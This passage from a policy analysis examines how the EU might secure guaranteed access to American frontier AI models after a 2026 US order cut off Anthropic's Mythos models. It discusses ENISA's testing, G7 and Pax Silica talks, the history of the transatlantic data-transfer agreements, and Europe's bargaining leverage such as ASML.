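The order may not have required Anthropic to withhold the older Preview from ENISA. Anthropic's statement named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the Preview. If the order did not cover that model, Anthropic was being cautious, as other suppliers are when they do more than sanctions require.

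The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received it three months earlier. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September with better cybersecurity skills. By early December, apparently no one had announced that the agency had a newer version.

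BDM links ENISA's tests to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article mainly requires developers to test their own models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new powers under the Act, which took effect in August, may still have made Anthropic more willing to cooperate.

The delay removed most of the benefit. Eight weeks after the Commission's announcement, anyone with enough chips could get similar hacking abilities by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, without permission from Anthropic or Washington. Testing by one agency also does little for a Spanish hospital that wants to check its own software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools.

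### The G7, Pax Silica and Canada

Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. At the opening, officials from several countries proposed a "trusted partners" scheme to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would let chosen countries or companies use the most advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also had to catch up, as The National (2026) reports. French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

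Lutnick himself used the phrase "trusted partners" on 26 June, when he let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he meant American ones. The whole order ended four days later, which removed the immediate problem and probably much of the pressure for a scheme. Reiners's claim in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit is too strong, because the order had ended. Still, no agreement on trusted partners seems to have been reached by December.

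The EU made its most direct request for guaranteed access when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies and reduce their dependence on China for critical minerals. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections in late June after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The guarantees mattered to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not receive even an informal assurance.

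The EU thus protected its freedom to decide what it exports, but gained no protection against American decisions. It also signed before it had an answer on access, although its signature was the simplest thing it could have withheld. Refusing to join would also have had drawbacks, because Europe needs minerals from outside China as much as the United States does. The EU remains a member and, as far as is publicly known, still has no guarantee of access.

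Reiners also reports that the EU and Canada want to cooperate to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. In October this was still a plan, and by December it seems to have produced no joint model or purchase. Tanner and colleagues rank Canada among the leading countries for models and data, so it could contribute these as well as bargaining power. But a partnership with Canada would not free Europeans from foreign legal demands. In 2024, for example, an Ontario court upheld an order for OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data stored in France, Britain and Australia. A partnership could usefully include rules for such orders.

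### Three agreements on personal data

Europe has negotiated with Washington over American power in the cloud before. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect them adequately. To let American companies receive such data more easily, the Commission approved three successive arrangements:

| | Safe Harbour | Privacy Shield | Data Privacy Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
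| In use | 2000–2015 | 2016–2020 | Since 2023 |
| Main promise | Companies certify that they follow privacy principles | Written American assurances about surveillance and an official to handle complaints | A presidential order limiting surveillance and a special review court |
| Outcome | EU's highest court annulled it | Same court annulled it | EU's General Court upheld it in 2025, appeal lodged |

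Safe Harbour bound companies but not the American government, whose security laws took priority over the agreement's privacy principles. Max Schrems challenged Safe Harbour after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data American intelligence agencies collected. The Privacy Shield added promises from the government, including one to provide an ombudsperson in the State Department. In Schrems II, the court found that this official was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

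The current framework relies on an order President Biden signed in 2022, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. Europeans can complain to a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The order offers better protection than earlier US commitments, but a president can still revoke it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees these safeguards, which left it unable to take formal decisions. The General Court still upheld the framework that September, because it judged the framework as it stood when the Commission approved it in 2023.

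European judges ended the first two arrangements because the American promises were too weak, not because Washington had broken them. The United States then offered better terms. It had a commercial reason to do so, since American companies would otherwise have had trouble serving European customers. Trade continued after each judgment because companies could use standard contractual clauses instead.

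These advantages mostly disappear in talks about AI models, because the United States decides whether American models may be exported, whereas Europe decides whether its own personal data may leave. If an American official blocks a model, no European court can reverse the decision, and no standard clause can substitute for US permission. More encouragingly, the US government can build a working complaints procedure for foreigners when it wants an agreement badly enough.

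### What Washington could realistically promise

The US government is unlikely to promise unconditional access, because it will want to be able to stop a model it considers dangerous. It has also been inconsistent about which allies it trusts. A January 2025 rule limiting AI chip exports put several EU members in a middle group whose purchases were capped. The Trump administration withdrew the rule within months.

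A narrower promise that covered only certain public bodies would be easier to keep. In June officials feared that members of the public could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but an agency such as ENISA, which would use the model under supervision, posed little of that risk. Washington and its allies could agree in advance on a list of public bodies that keep access during such a scare, unless the US government gives a specific reason to exclude one. Developers would need to verify these users beforehand so that they could close other accounts and leave the listed bodies' accounts open.

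The agreement could also require Washington to warn allied governments before an order takes effect and explain the concern to them in confidence. Even 48 hours' notice would let a ministry save its work and start its fallback model. An allied government could ask for a review within, say, a week. These terms would resemble what Washington granted its own organisations on 26 June, so it has no obvious reason to reject them. But they would not help the private companies that Europe's economy depends on, or prevent a president from abandoning the agreement.

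### Is access worth bargaining for?

Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee access because the fear of a cut-off pushes Europeans towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. He points out that the Trump administration accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China to avoid losing the market to Huawei. The administration also wants European help against China's hold on minerals. His argument shows why a guarantee would be in America's interest, but the administration has heard much of it from Macron and others and has still not offered one.

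Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, wrote a blog post about what he calls the digital sovereignty trap. According to Reiners, Helberg dismissed European ambitions as backward and counterproductive. Reiners objects that he ignored the reasons for them. A government that has just lost access to a model for nearly three weeks will want those reasons addressed.

*Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) makes an economic case against sovereignty rules, arguing that a ban on American providers would mostly hurt Europeans. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that businesses can gain five to ten times what they pay for a frontier model's output. SemiAnalysis also ranks providers of AI computing, and only three in its top three tiers have their headquarters in the EU. In one of its training scenarios, using a provider one tier lower raises total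 costs by about 15%. Barczentewicz warns that a Europe that set itself apart from both American and Chinese technology would end up dependent on both. He would rather speed up permits, power connections and investment, and keep Europe close to the United States on export controls.

His institute receives money from companies with interests on both sides of the debate. His cost argument is good where a task needs a frontier model, and he accepts that the cost may be modest for simpler work. Two later events weaken his case. He wrote in May that the gap between closed and open-weight models had widened, but by December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind. He also expected trust among allies to determine access, but the June order made no exception for allies. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act is milder than the ban he feared, because it restricts public buyers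 and leaves most of their contracts open to American companies.

Caffarra rejects bargaining from the opposite direction. She criticises *Europe 2031*, a scenario of Europe's economic decline without frontier models. By her account, it suggests giving American cloud companies energy and building permits in exchange for guaranteed access. She expects the terms to last only while Europe has an alternative, as with the manufacturers' bargain described earlier. She points to the owners of app stores and search engines, who she says took more for themselves once European businesses depended on them.

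The permits-for-access deal is also flawed because the cloud companies cannot promise what the US government will do. But data centres in Europe would give European governments some leverage. An American company cannot easily move a building and its power connection home after a dispute, and a European operator might be able to run other models there.

Guaranteed access is worth less to an agency that has a good fallback model. Suppose an agency expects one cut-off every five years, which would cost it €1 million if it had no fallback. Its average loss is €200,000 a year, and a guarantee that Washington honours half the time would save €100,000 of this. If the agency has a fallback that can do 80% of the work, its average loss is only €40,000 and the same guarantee saves €20,000, so it can refuse an expensive deal. A cyber defence team that faces the same losses, but whose fallback can do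 only 20% of its work, would still save €80,000, so it has more reason to negotiate.

This supports a middle position. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls for a third way between total technological independence and submission. The Commission's own research centre, as quoted by Barczentewicz, recommends "selective rebalancing". A government following this approach would secure the services it cannot do without and keep buying American ones for everything else. Choosing those services is difficult because every ministry can argue that its own work is essential. The calculation offers one way to decide, since it estimates how much of the work would stop and what that would cost.

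### Europe's bargaining assets

Europe's most valuable asset is ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. SemiAnalysis projects that in 2027 AI will use 86% of the output from the leading production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. American developers therefore want TSMC to expand, which it cannot do without ASML's machines.

A threat to stop deliveries would still be hard to believe. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the Commission could not carry out the threat by itself, and ASML would lose some of its largest customers. Its machines also depend on light-source technology made in California, which Washington could withhold in return. Stopping deliveries would also take effect slowly. An American order can stop a model within hours, but chip factories would keep using the machines they have, so developers might not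 notice a shortage for months, and by then Europe would be short of chips too.

Europe could more plausibly reconsider helping the United States against China. The Netherlands restricts ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to China, in line with American policy. Relaxing the restrictions would bring ASML revenue and undermine an important American goal. But Washington knows that European governments increasingly regard China as a security risk themselves. It might believe a threat to allow sales of older machines, but it is unlikely to believe one that includes the newest.

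The asset Macron had in mind is the size of the European market. As noted earlier, Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn around €43 billion a year from cloud services in Europe. A gradual shift away from these companies is credible, and European governments can begin one by giving new contracts to suppliers that Washington cannot cut off, without making any threat. An immediate boycott is not credible, because hospitals and tax offices could not work without the American services.

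The draft Act could give the EU something to offer in return for guaranteed access. A country whose companies want to compete for Level 3 contracts must not impede the supply of their most advanced technology. If Washington accepted binding limits on cut-offs, the Commission could count that in favour of recognising the United States as an associated country. The immediate reward would be small because Level 3 covers less than a tenth of public contracts, and the United States would also have to meet the other five conditions. But American companies would have a commercial reason to ask their government for the guarantee, as they did when they needed the data agreements.
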